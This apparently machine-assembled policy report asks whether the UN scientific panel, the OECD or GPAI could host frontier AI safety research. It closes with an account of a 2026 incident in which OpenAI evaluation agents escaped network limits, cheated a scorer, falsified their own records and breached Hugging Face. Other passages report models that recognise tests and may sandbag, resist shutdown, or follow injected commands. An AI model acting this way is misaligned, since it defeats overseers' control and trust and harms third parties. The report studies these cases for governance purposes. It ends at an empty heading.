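# Can the UN, the Global Partnership on AI and similar bodies host frontier AI safety research, or is a new institution needed?

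## What frontier AI safety research needs from an international host

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models and agents at a given time, including unreleased ones. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of tasks, such as writing, programming and interpreting images. An agent is a system that uses such a model to plan and carry out a long series of steps with little human oversight. Frontier AI safety research is scientific work on the severe risks of these systems, such as their use in cyberattacks or weapons development and the possibility that people lose control of them. Companies in the United States and China build most frontier models, but the risks cross borders. Since at least 2023, researchers and governments have debated whether an international body should carry out or sponsor part of the research, and whether an existing body could do it.

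Three organisations are often suggested as possible hosts. The United Nations (UN) includes nearly all the world's states, each with one vote in its General Assembly. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is a group of mostly wealthy democracies that compare policies, collect statistics and agree on common principles. The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), now hosted by the OECD, is a group of governments that sponsors expert work on responsible AI.

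International bodies are funded by assessed and voluntary contributions. Members owe assessed contributions under a fixed scale, which at the UN depends chiefly on national income. Voluntary contributions come from members or other donors, often for one named project. Assessed contributions recur every year, but the membership has to agree on the budget, so a new programme competes with all the existing ones. A few willing governments can provide voluntary money much faster, but any of them can stop paying. An expert committee with a small staff can manage that uncertainty, but a laboratory that has hired engineers and leased computers for three years is in a much worse position if a donor leaves after one.

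### Four kinds of work

The closest thing to an agreed list of research topics comes from a May 2026 meeting in Singapore of more than 100 participants from 13 countries, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) sorts the topics into four areas. Risk assessment measures how likely and how severe a harm is. Development covers ways to specify, build and verify safer systems. Control covers monitoring a running system and intervening when it misbehaves. Societal resilience, which became a separate area in the 2026 edition, covers preparation for failures that happen despite the other measures.

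These areas follow an AI system from design to use. A prospective host instead needs the work divided by what researchers do, into synthesis, testing, original research and incident investigation. A literature review and a simulated break-in can both count as risk assessment, but they require entirely different institutions.

Synthesis means gathering and weighing existing research for policymakers, without new experiments. The main current example is the *International AI Safety Report*, whose second edition Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published in February. More than 30 people wrote it, with advice from nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations. The secretariat that organises the work has fourteen named members, nine at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, and five at Mila, a research institute in Quebec. To take on this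 kind of work, an existing organisation would need a mandate, a procedure for choosing experts, a review process and an office of about that size. The UN and the OECD already run many expert assessments on other subjects, so little of this would be new to them.

Testing means measuring what a model can do, how it behaves and how well its safeguards hold. In the Singapore scheme it falls under risk assessment. For example, AISI published results on 1 December 2026 from tests on a simulated computer network called Zero Energy. An organisation that took on testing would have to employ engineers, run secured computers and negotiate with developers over each model, or pay a contractor to do so.

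Original research produces new methods and experimental findings. One of its costlier branches is research on pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of building a model, in which the model learns from text on the scale of the whole web. Researchers remove dangerous material from the text, train a model on what remains and check which abilities the model lacks as a result. Casper and Mindermann regard such filtering as currently the hardest safeguard to remove from a model that anyone can download. They also warn that the experiments are expensive, error-prone and slow to produce results. A host could build its own laboratory for this work, or it could fund outside teams and distribute what they produce. Funding looks far easier to fit into an existing organisation. It would also suit a product like a shared filter for bioweapon protocols, which is easy to distribute and which developers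 can share without losing a competitive advantage.

Incident investigation establishes what happened, and why, after an AI system has done harm or escaped its constraints. In the prominent case of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) is about this breach. Under societal resilience, Casper and Mindermann call for shared reporting of serious incidents, which they compare to the way rival aircraft manufacturers pool accident data. Air-accident investigators in most countries also have a legal right to the wreckage and flight recorders, but no international body has a right to the equivalent evidence in an AI incident, which consists of a company's logs, its records of the model's written reasoning and the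 memories of its staff. To take on this work, a host would need such a right, or at least a standing agreement with the developers, and people ready to start within days.

### What one test required

Zero Energy is a cyber range, a simulated network in which testers let a model try to break in. AISI's earlier range, The Last Ones, simulated a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company, which AISI estimated would take human experts 20 hours. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI then built harder ranges. Its engineers had left a weak path for the model to find in the earlier ranges, but AISI built Zero Energy to learn whether a model could discover and exploit a way in that nobody had planted, according to its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

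Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the test took five months to prepare. AISI worked with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. OpenAI supplied a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, which AISI tested from 10 to 13 November with the model's cyber safeguards switched off. The model took over the network in all 12 runs. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, did so in all 11 runs that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI states in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that these results do not describe the models as available to the public, with safeguards on. Constantin also reported a misconfiguration in the test.

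A team that only synthesised published research could not have known any of this in early November, because finding it out required running the test. An international organisation could easily afford the computing. By Constantin's account, the median successful run of GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168 in model usage, so a dozen runs at that price come to about $2,000. It is much less clear how the organisation would get the scarcer things the test required, which were five months of specialists' time, the help of a national security agency, and a developer willing to hand over an unreleased model with its protections removed.

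### Six requirements

The Zero Energy case illustrates most of what a host would need. We assess existing and proposed bodies against six requirements, whose importance varies with the kind of work.

Model access is what an outside researcher may see or use, from the public product to unreleased models, internal records and staff. How much access is enough depends on the experiment. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, thought that outsiders could develop evaluations and stage trial attacks through an API, which lets outside software send queries to a model. Research into a model's internal workings needs its weights, the learned numbers that in effect are the model, though perhaps not the newest model's weights. The view that an API is enough for evaluations has become harder to defend since 2023, because some models now detect when they are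 being tested. Casper and Mindermann cite the outside evaluator Apollo Research, which found that Anthropic's Claude 4.6 remarked on being tested so often that Apollo's evaluations could not give reliable evidence of how well aligned the model was. Sending more queries does little to solve this problem. Developers also use their most capable models internally first, when outsiders have no access to them. An international host would need privileged access for testing and incident investigation, but not for synthesis of research if others publish enough.

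Safety research also needs computing power and skilled staff, in proportions that vary by project. Zero Energy required mainly labour. A programme of pretraining experiments would also require a great deal of computing, since each change to the training text means training another model. Staff may be harder to secure in both cases, because an international organisation with fixed salary grades would be competing with AI companies for the same few people. Ho and colleagues also objected that a successful international laboratory might draw safety researchers away from the developers, where they can see the systems up close and where somebody has to apply the results. They suggested dual appointments, which would ease the shortage but would also put people on a developer's payroll in charge of examining that developer's models.

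A host has to work quickly. AISI had about three weeks between starting its test and publishing the results, and OpenAI launched the model during that time. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote that AISI had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer". An organisation whose members approve a work programme once a year could not have scheduled that test, though it might have let a standing team do so. Research summaries also become outdated quickly. The *International AI Safety Report* came out in February 2026, and by April a model had completed an attack simulation that no earlier model had managed. Incident investigators have even less time, because logs get overwritten and people start to agree on a story.

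A host must be able to protect both developers' secrets and dangerous findings. Developers' weights and training methods are worth billions to them, and Ho and colleagues pointed out that a researcher with access could copy the weights, imitate the model from its outputs or work out how to build another. Findings can be dangerous too. When a model breaks into a network that follows good security practice, the record of the run amounts to instructions for doing so. Part of the solution may be technical. Casper and Mindermann describe evaluation systems in which the tester never holds the weights and the developer never learns exactly which tests the tester ran. They consider such systems feasible, but much of the engineering remains undone, and nobody has decided how much access each type of evaluation needs. If somebody finishes that work, bodies that developers do not fully trust could do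 testing that is closed to them now. Until then, a host needs vetted staff, secure premises and rules that bind its own member governments.

A host must be independent of both the companies it studies and the governments that pay for it. Bengio and colleagues had full discretion over their text and made no specific policy recommendations, which leaves governments less to dispute. Ho and colleagues also wanted a buffer between the experts and the officials who act on their findings. Testers are more exposed than writers because, where access depends on a developer's goodwill, a tester who publishes an embarrassing result has reason to fear losing access to the next model. A legal right of access would remove that fear, and so far only governments can grant one. A laboratory that depends on voluntary contributions from two or three states will also find it hard to publish findings those states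 dislike.

Finally, a host needs the participation of the states where frontier models are built, above all the United States and China. Their laws govern the developers, so they can compel or forbid access, and a host without them would be studying frontier AI from the outside. At the Singapore meeting, scientists from American and Chinese companies agreed on a research agenda, but they signed as individuals and did not commit their employers or governments. Wider participation also makes secrecy harder to maintain. Ho and colleagues proposed restricting membership as one remedy for leaks, yet they also wanted membership to become broad in the long run so that developers around the world would recognise the research. A club of like-minded states can easily restrict its membership, but the UN cannot, and its inclusiveness is much of the reason for choosing it.

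### Who did what in 2023

Ho and colleagues, from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities, also drew up a table of functions that international institutions might perform for advanced AI. For each function, the table lists the international efforts that existed at the time.

| Function | Existing international efforts, 2023 |
|---|---|
| Conduct or support AI safety research | None listed |
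| Build consensus on opportunities and risks | OECD, GPAI, G7, ITU |
| Develop frontier AI | None listed |
| Distribute and enable access to AI | None listed |
| Set safety norms and standards | ISO/IEC |
| Support implementation of standards | None listed |
| Monitor compliance | None listed |
| Control inputs | Semiconductor export controls |

The G7 is a forum of seven large industrial democracies, the ITU is the UN's telecommunications agency, and ISO and IEC are the main international bodies for technical standards. All four entries in the consensus row refer to talking and writing, in the form of principles, policy monitoring, conferences and expert reports. This work is close to synthesis but broader, because it covers the benefits of AI as well as its risks.

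The first row leaves out two proposals that Ho and colleagues mentioned in their text as possible beginnings of multilateral safety research: a British Foundation Model Taskforce and an American Multilateral AI Research Institute. Both were still exploratory at the time. They expected an international research project to struggle with access to models and the diversion of talent. For a consensus body, they worried about politicisation and limited scientific knowledge. They left open whether new institutions or expanded existing ones should take on these functions, and outlined models for both cases.

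Governments have since set up national institutes to test advanced AI, and in 2024 they linked these institutes in an international network. Britain's AISI, founded in 2023, has studied more than 30 frontier systems. The *International AI Safety Report* has appeared in two editions, and in August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts. The report and the panel both belong in the row that was already the fullest. The institutes do run experiments, but each belongs to the government that founded it, so most of the new capacity for safety research is national.

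## The UN scientific panel on AI

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN panel) assesses AI research for the member states of the United Nations. Its founding resolution allows it to do very little besides synthesize existing research, although reporting to nearly every government in the world makes it an obvious candidate to host frontier safety research.

### The terms of resolution 79/325

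The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), better known as resolution 79/325, sets up the panel and a yearly meeting on AI policy, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Assembly told the panel to issue assessments "synthesizing and analysing existing research" on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. The word "existing" excludes original research and also testing, because a test produces new evidence.

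Incident investigation is a less clear case. The panel may analyse what others have published about an incident, as it did in its September 2026 brief on the breach of Hugging Face. But the Assembly gave it no power to demand evidence. Members may "consult informally with external experts", so developers can choose whether to brief them.

The panel must submit one report a year to the Assembly, and it may add thematic briefs whenever it thinks they are necessary. The briefs are probably more useful for frontier AI, because the panel can choose their subjects and timing without waiting for governments to agree.

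All of the panel's work must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". Members may describe a risk and the known ways of reducing it, but they may not tell governments to adopt one. This restriction matters little for a synthesis of research but would matter more for an incident investigation. Air-accident investigators usually finish with safety recommendations to the manufacturer, the airline or the regulator, and an inquiry that could not make them would lose much of its value.

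In the preamble, the Assembly limited the panel and the Dialogue to the non-military domain, which excludes autonomous weapons. The panel has also read the limit as excluding chemical and biological risks where they concern the military. The limit is harder to apply in cybersecurity, because a criminal gang and an army can use the same model. Co-chair Yoshua Bengio told the Assembly in June that the panel covers criminal and terrorist uses. A committee that reads papers can work with the distinction between those uses and military ones, but a testing team would find it awkward. Tests like Zero Energy draw on national security agencies, which do not separate military from civilian knowledge.

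The 40 members serve in a personal capacity for three years. At most two may share a nationality or an affiliation, UN employees are ineligible, and one co-chair must come from a developed country and the other from a developing one. Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest, and members must keep their disclosures current. These rules are sensible for a review committee that wants readers in every region to trust it, but they would be a poor hiring policy for a laboratory. People with hands-on experience of frontier models are concentrated in a few countries, and the rules allow only two members from each.

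The panel relies on borrowed staff and voluntary contributions, which can sustain a yearly report but not a laboratory. The Secretary-General is to provide a secretariat "within existing resources and mandates" by drawing on staff from across the UN system, which means the Assembly voted no new money. It encouraged voluntary contributions from states, foundations and the private sector, and wanted these made public. The clause on contributions does not bar AI developers from giving.

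Finally, the Assembly "may" decide whether to continue these terms at its eighty-second session, which opens in September 2027. It would do so as part of a review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement in which states first committed to creating the panel. The resolution sets no expiry date, and the current members serve until February 2029. But until the review is over, nobody can assure a donor or a prospective employee that the panel will keep its present form.

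### The appointment and the American objection

The General Assembly adopted the resolution by consensus. The United States did not demand a recorded vote on it, though at the same meeting it demanded one on a text about cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

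An open call for candidates from 25 September to 31 October 2025 drew over 2,600 applications from more than 140 countries, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. Secretary-General António Guterres recommended 19 women and 21 men from 37 countries. Only the United States, China and Germany have two members each.

When the list came before the Assembly in February 2026, the United States asked for a recorded vote. Its representative expressed a "strong objection" to the panel "as currently constituted" and called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She argued that the UN should concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not try to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection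 Unit Members* reports 117 votes in favour and 2 against (the United States and Paraguay), with Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The other 72 member states did not vote. The Inquirer reported that American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China.

Several delegations replied. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, regretted the vote and repeated the bloc's call for fair inclusion in AI governance. Spain, also speaking for Costa Rica, said that AI creates an interdependence that no state can govern alone. Mexico praised the balance of disciplines and regions on the list. Ukraine, which supported the panel but abstained, objected to one expert, nominated by Russia, who it said kept close links with Russian institutions, including a large state-owned bank.

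These replies answered only half of the American case. The fear of regulation hardly applies to the panel, which can neither set rules nor recommend them. The doubt about competence is more serious, and speeches about inclusion do not answer it. A reasonable answer for synthesis is that the competence lies with the 40 members, and the UN secretariat neither directs their scientific work nor reviews their findings. That answer does not extend to testing, because the UN has given the panel no engineers or secure premises.

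The panel can summarise published research without the US government's approval, and two American scientists help it do so. But the US government considers the panel an overreach, so it is unlikely to press American companies to give the panel access to unreleased models.

### Four months from first meeting to report

The panel first met on 3 March 2026 and elected two co-chairs: Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who also chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. The members had about four months to produce something for the Global Dialogue, which was to open on 6 July.

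They divided themselves into seven working groups:

- AI science and its likely trajectory
- uses in science, health, education and agriculture
- the economy
- security, systems and the environment
- human rights, information and democracy
- culture, individual autonomy and child safety
- management, governance and reliability

Members ranked the working groups they wanted to join. Everyone could read every group's drafts and attend its meetings, and a volunteer in each group kept it on schedule. In April the whole panel met in Madrid for three days, its only in-person meeting during drafting. The members agreed on the report's structure there and set up a small editorial group to handle urgent decisions, with at least one volunteer from each working group. After that, most members had two or three meetings a week. They held more than 60 online meetings in all.

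Bengio and Ressa described this process to the Assembly on 19 June, in the United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026). In Madrid, the members had discussed what would happen if one of them disagreed strongly enough to hold up the whole report. They decided that each member would read the finished text and sign off or decline, and that the report would record any refusal at the end, so no single member could veto what the majority believed. Nobody refused, and the published text claims a "broad consensus" without committing each member to every point.

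Ressa said that forty scientists who must agree "build toward the center", and that the most contested findings need the most evidence and negotiation. In her view, governments should therefore read the report as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". By her account, scientists from rival states agreed on most issues with little trouble, and the debate was instead between those who stressed risks and those who stressed opportunities.

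This is a drawback for frontier safety, because the most severe risks have the thinnest evidence and a process that moves towards the centre will tend to understate them. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes the press release, in which Bengio, speaking for himself, said that science currently cannot guarantee that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, whether by itself or through malicious users. The report's summary has the milder statement that the gap between capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". However, few documents on AI risk carry the names of Chinese, Russian, Iranian, Israeli and American scientists together, and a minimum position they all accept has some value to diplomats.

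The other worry was the panel's independence from industry. The European Union's delegate asked how the panel manages conflicts of interest when many members have ties to technology companies, AI laboratories or national institutes. Ressa listed continuing disclosures, confidentiality arrangements and strict limits on who may see documents or attend meetings. Britain had urged the members in February to publish their operating procedures, and in June it was still asking whether they would publish their methodology. In September, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) alleged that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it assessed, and reported that the UN had acknowledged conflicts.

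Tony Oweke, who had negotiated on AI at the UN for 134 developing countries, said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments want assessments that take account of political realities, but scientists need freedom from political influence to produce credible ones. The panel's procedure favours the scientists, because governments don't approve its text as they do, line by line, with the climate panel's summaries.

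### What the report found on frontier risk

The panel released its preliminary report on 1 July. The UN had announced an annual report for that month, but the members judged that they didn't have time to make it comprehensive and postponed the first full report to 2027.

The text has a chapter of eight cross-cutting findings and another with a section for each working group. Two of the findings are mainly about frontier risk: that capabilities are advancing faster than anyone can measure or govern them, and that agents change the problem of governance. One section covers both security and the environment, and the sections on AI science and governance return to testing and oversight. By a rough page count, all of this takes up about a fifth of the body. The rest covers jobs, schools, farming, minority languages, disinformation and children's rights, among other subjects. The Assembly had asked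 for that breadth, and some of its members want to keep it. India's delegate said in June that risks should not become the panel's "sole focus" and that it should give equal attention to how developing countries can benefit.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) found that companies largely design the methods used to evaluate the safety of their own models. Government experts mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share. Assurance about frontier models therefore depends largely on developers' goodwill, whereas drugs and aircraft are independently assessed. The tests are also becoming less informative, because some models have memorised the answers, others score almost perfectly, and those that recognise a test could underperform on purpose. One promising remedy is a classifier that uses a model's internal activations to predict, for example, whether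 the model is being honest. Outsiders can check such a classifier on closed models only if developers give trusted evaluators deeper access.

The panel found no reliable method of keeping control of highly autonomous systems, and it noted growing evidence that agents already violate instructions. In laboratory settings, models have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. The panel also described AI's growing role in AI research. On RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks, agents outperformed human researchers on tasks of up to two hours but did worse on eight-hour tasks. The panel warned that these results understated what current models can do, because models had improved since the results were published. Attackers have also tricked widely used coding agents into running malicious commands, in up to 84 per cent of attempts, by hiding instructions in documentation or code.

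The most detailed passage covers cyberattack capabilities, particularly those of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Models of this generation had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in code that automated tools had run five million times. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in its Firefox browser in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. On CyberGym, a benchmark of 1,507 tasks in which an agent must reproduce known vulnerabilities, the best score rose from 22.6 per cent to 83.1 per cent in about a year.

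The panel measured none of this itself. For the newest and most worrying model, it cited Anthropic's and Mozilla's own accounts, and so depended on the goodwill it had warned about a few pages earlier. For severe risks more generally, it drew on the *International AI Safety Report*. Ressa told the Assembly that the panel had relied on that report's synthesis of impacts and risks, so part of the UN text summarizes an existing synthesis. Britain's delegate asked how the panel would avoid duplicating the other report. The panel could fairly reply that its version reaches governments that took no part in the earlier one, but wider distribution does little for the science.

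The members also named seven areas, as examples, in which they could not yet draw confident conclusions:

- whether productivity gains in single tasks add up across an economy
- the effects on labour markets
- chemical and biological misuse by non-state actors
- energy, water and other environmental costs
- the global supply chain of AI
- how well governance instruments work in practice
- effects on individuals and on society as a whole

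Only the third is squarely a frontier safety problem. The panel wrote that studies show AI is lowering the expertise needed to develop and deploy bioengineered agents, but that the extent of the risk and the conditions under which it could lead to a deliberate pandemic remain poorly understood. The list omits control of AI agents, although the panel calls it an unsolved problem in the section on security.

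At the launch, a reporter asked what would help fill the gaps. According to the United Nations transcript, Bengio called for more investment in research on safety, security and social effects conducted outside the companies that build the models. Ressa put independent access first, since everyone except the developers sees only what the developers choose to share. Closing the biological gap, for instance, would probably take controlled experiments on capable models with their safeguards off. The panel can point out the need for such experiments, but others have to run them.

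Another reporter, from Al Jazeera, asked why the panel had not recommended an international body to examine models before release. The United States had just restored access to two Anthropic models it had forced off the market. Bengio answered that recommendations were not the panel's role. Ressa added that this restraint makes the report "usable in Washington and Beijing and Manila". Both answers are correct under the resolution, which means the UN's scientific body on AI cannot advise the UN on whether the world needs a testing institution.

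The panel came closest to addressing who could host safety research in a passage about dialogue. Its members wrote that existing venues, including the OECD's partnership on AI and the institutes' network, are "thematic, partial and ad hoc". They called a UN-based platform "one promising option" for continuous talks between frontier developers, states and scientists. Participants could discuss test results there, but the platform would have no means of producing them.

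### Staff and money

The last page of the report lists 21 people who served the panel. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, coordinated the secretariat. Eight others from his office worked on coordination and support (three), fundraising and logistics (two), and communications (three). Three people from the United Nations University helped with editing and drafting. To protect the panel's independence, they were meant to report to the panel on content and to the university only on administrative matters. Nine more people, from bodies such as the UN's telecommunications, education and human rights agencies, acted as rapporteurs.

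The 21 people listed outnumber the 14 who run the *International AI Safety Report*, but the list does not show how many of them worked full time, and the rapporteurs belong to other agencies. Only three people were listed as drafting and editing, the same number as handled communications. Nobody on the list was assigned to test models or run experiments, which is unsurprising given the panel's mandate.

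The same page thanks four donors: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic organisation. The secretariat wrote that without them the panel "would not have been able to carry out its responsibilities". So the existing resources that the Assembly had counted on were not enough even for one preliminary report. The page gives no amounts and no total budget, so readers cannot tell how heavily the panel depends on any one donor. This is a serious omission because the panel's independence is still debated.

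In his June briefing to the General Assembly, co-chair Bengio told delegates that the Madrid retreat, which Spain had offered to host, had been vital and that the panel would need more like it. He asked them to "please" keep funding such meetings. A retreat for 40 people costs little by the standards of frontier AI, so his having to make this request suggests how short of money the panel is.

The UN's regular budget is short of cash, so it can provide little relief for a programme that depends on "existing resources". When Guterres introduced the report on 1 July, he first described a problem with the UN's finances. Member states do not always pay their assessed contributions in full or on time, and under the old rules the UN had to return "unspent" money that it had never received. The Assembly had just agreed to stop this on a trial basis.

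### The Global Dialogue and the 2027 review

The panel presents its findings to the Global Dialogue, which first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with El Salvador and Estonia as co-chairs. The resolution gave the meeting few means of prescribing anything, although Ressa had told reporters a few days before it that "the prescribing happens next week in Geneva". A Dialogue lasts at most two days and includes a plenary open to companies and civil society, a segment for ministers, a presentation of the panel's report and thematic discussions. Safe, secure and trustworthy AI is one of seven subjects on the agenda, which also includes capacity gaps, human rights and open-source software. The co-chairs write a summary at the end. The Assembly provided for no vote or negotiated text at this first meeting, so participants could discuss the findings but not adopt a decision based on them.

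Governments are due to negotiate at the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027. The panel's first full annual report is to inform that meeting, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page. Its co-chairs will consult governments on "common understandings" about AI governance priorities. The result will feed into the review of the Global Digital Compact, where the General Assembly may also decide the panel's future.

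States made it fairly clear what they want from the panel at the June briefing, where more than 30 delegations spoke. Most developing countries asked for help in closing the gap in computing power, skills and infrastructure. The Group of 77 and China hoped for "concrete and actionable recommendations", which Bengio had to decline. India and Russia wanted the panel to keep strictly to its mandate, although Russia also asked what science could offer on human oversight of self-improving systems. The European Union wanted faster products between annual reports and suggested nine subjects for briefs, including cybersecurity and malicious use by non-state actors. Britain came closest to the needs of frontier research by asking the panel to help spread evaluation methods and shared tools. Uganda said that developing countries lack the basic scientific infrastructure to evaluate advanced systems.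 No delegation proposed that the panel test models itself, and the United States did not speak.

The panel's own plans in June were also not closely related to frontier safety. It was discussing briefs on the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance instruments, with possible later ones on space, quantum technology, courts and financial markets. After the Hugging Face breach, the first brief it published was about loss of control. The members could change course within weeks because the resolution lets them choose their subjects, and it would be wise to keep that freedom in any revision of the mandate in 2027.

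The review could in principle go much further. A majority like February's could delete the word "existing", let the panel commission experiments or attach a technical unit to it. The United States objected to the panel "as currently constituted", which leaves open whether it would accept a different one. But an Assembly vote would not provide engineers, a multi-year budget or agreements with developers, and without them a panel with a wider mandate would do much the same work as it does today.

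## The UN panel's study of the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

The UN panel's first thematic brief, published on 21 September 2026, examined a group of AI agents that got out of an OpenAI evaluation and into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. An outside team had studied much of the same incident from inside OpenAI a few weeks earlier, so readers can compare what a UN body and on-site investigators could each learn about a frontier incident.

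### The incident

According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the incident lasted from May to July 2026. Agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and evaluations got past network restrictions and communicated across runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate. They cheated an evaluator, tried to hide it, and compromised parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems, all without a human directing the individual steps.

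The best-documented week began on 7 July. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit a specified flaw in a piece of software and retrieve a string of data as proof. Some tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents given one of these often started looking for a way to cheat. The evaluation organisation METR reconstructed what followed in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. They attacked mainly to find out how the automated scorer worked, because they wrongly believed it would also check how they had obtained their answers. They don't seem to have been after the answers themselves, which they had already worked out how to produce.

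The known damage was small. According to Scientific American, Hugging Face said the intruder had reached several credentials and a limited set of internal datasets, and that it had found no evidence of changes to its public models. The agents also never copied themselves elsewhere. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) points out that their models kept running on OpenAI's computers throughout.

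### Who could see what

Hugging Face reported the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI confirmed five days later that its agents were responsible, according to the timeline in 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*. On 29 July OpenAI agreed to let METR investigate. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, the last ending on 16 August. METR published its report on 26 August, and OpenAI published its own fuller account the same day. The UN panel's brief followed 26 days later.

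| | Evidence about the incident | Who granted access | What it added |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Its own logs, models and staff | No one else's permission needed | Responsibility for the attack, then a fuller account |
| METR | Transcripts, messages and interviews | OpenAI | How the agents organised themselves, and their stated reasons |
| UN panel | Published accounts and wider research | No special access | An interpretation for governments |

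METR had unusually good access. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which its staff had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. When METR noted in its drafts that this set was incomplete, OpenAI responded by inviting the team back and supplying 1,196 transcripts, including some from the first set. It found these with a simpler search for any agent that had interacted with the message board. METR estimates that the final collection covers slightly more than 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board. METR significantly expanded and revised its report after each return visit, so a report based only on the first set would have been weaker.

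The team also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers. It could not query the main model involved, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted, or search OpenAI's infrastructure itself. It had to ask for datasets and trust OpenAI's descriptions of them. It checked these descriptions where it could, for example by tracing a random sample of 100 messages back to the agents that wrote them.

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process, so nobody could read them all in six days. METR gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, some copies of which had taken part in the incident. METR found that Sol made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. One summary did not make clear that an agent's action was plainly malicious. METR could not rule out that Sol had lied in some of its analysis.

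This reading took about $400,000 worth of model usage, which OpenAI provided free. That is about 200 times the model cost of a dozen Zero Energy runs. An international body investigating such an incident without the developer's help would need a budget for this, and preferably a model from another developer.

The UN panel had none of this material. It says its evidence came from disclosures by the two companies, METR's investigation and wider research. The company accounts and METR's report were already public by the end of August. The figures UN News reported from the brief, 1,200 agents and 70,000 messages, match METR's counts (*UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance*, Global Issues, 2026). A well-informed reader could have assembled the factual part of the brief without the UN.

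The panel therefore also inherited the gaps in METR's work. METR and OpenAI had agreed to leave out how the behaviour arose in training, the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own infrastructure, and whether OpenAI's safeguards worked. The panel discusses the training and the intrusion, but no independent investigator had checked OpenAI's account of either, and the panel had no means of doing so.

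### What the panel concluded

In its press release, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI called the neglect of basic cybersecurity the "default interpretation and immediate lesson" of the incident. The panel's second lesson, which it considered more serious, was that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they are doing.

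The proposed mechanism begins with training, in which developers reward agents for success on tasks and a program usually scores the results. An agent can earn the reward by exploiting a flaw in that program, which researchers call reward hacking, or by interfering with the scoring, which they call reward tampering. When training rewards either behavior, the agent becomes more likely to repeat it. The panel added that greater capability can make this worse, because a more capable agent is better at finding loopholes and at hiding that it used them.

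METR's evidence supports much of this as a description of behaviour. Agents joined the attack although they noted in their written reasoning that it was outside their assigned task. They also researched ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts contained some successful falsification, all of it in small experiments. METR has less evidence about causes. Showing that training produced these habits would require comparing the agents at different stages of training, which METR could not do.

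The panel defines loss of control as people being unable to reliably "direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous AI system. The incident qualifies if any one of these failures is enough, but not if all three are required. OpenAI failed to direct and constrain its agents for several days, but it could still stop them, since it owned the computers they ran on and later deactivated the main model. The panel avoids this question by treating the incident as a warning of one possible route to loss of control, and it separates what happened in 2026 from what more capable agents might do.

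The panel gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control. It notes that some experts find human marginalisation or extinction plausible while others think them highly unlikely, and says that no reliable estimate exists. The panel does not find the lack of an estimate reassuring. It also does not consider OpenAI's success in ending this incident to be evidence that people could end one involving more capable agents.

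The panel's most useful finding for choosing a host is that each company or government sees too few incidents to recognise all the patterns among them. The panel also wrote that a failure at one company can spread to others and abroad. This supports having an international body collect incident reports, as the OECD's incident monitor already does from public sources. The panel could not recommend this. It reviewed how aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity handle such reports and left the choice to governments.

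### The critics

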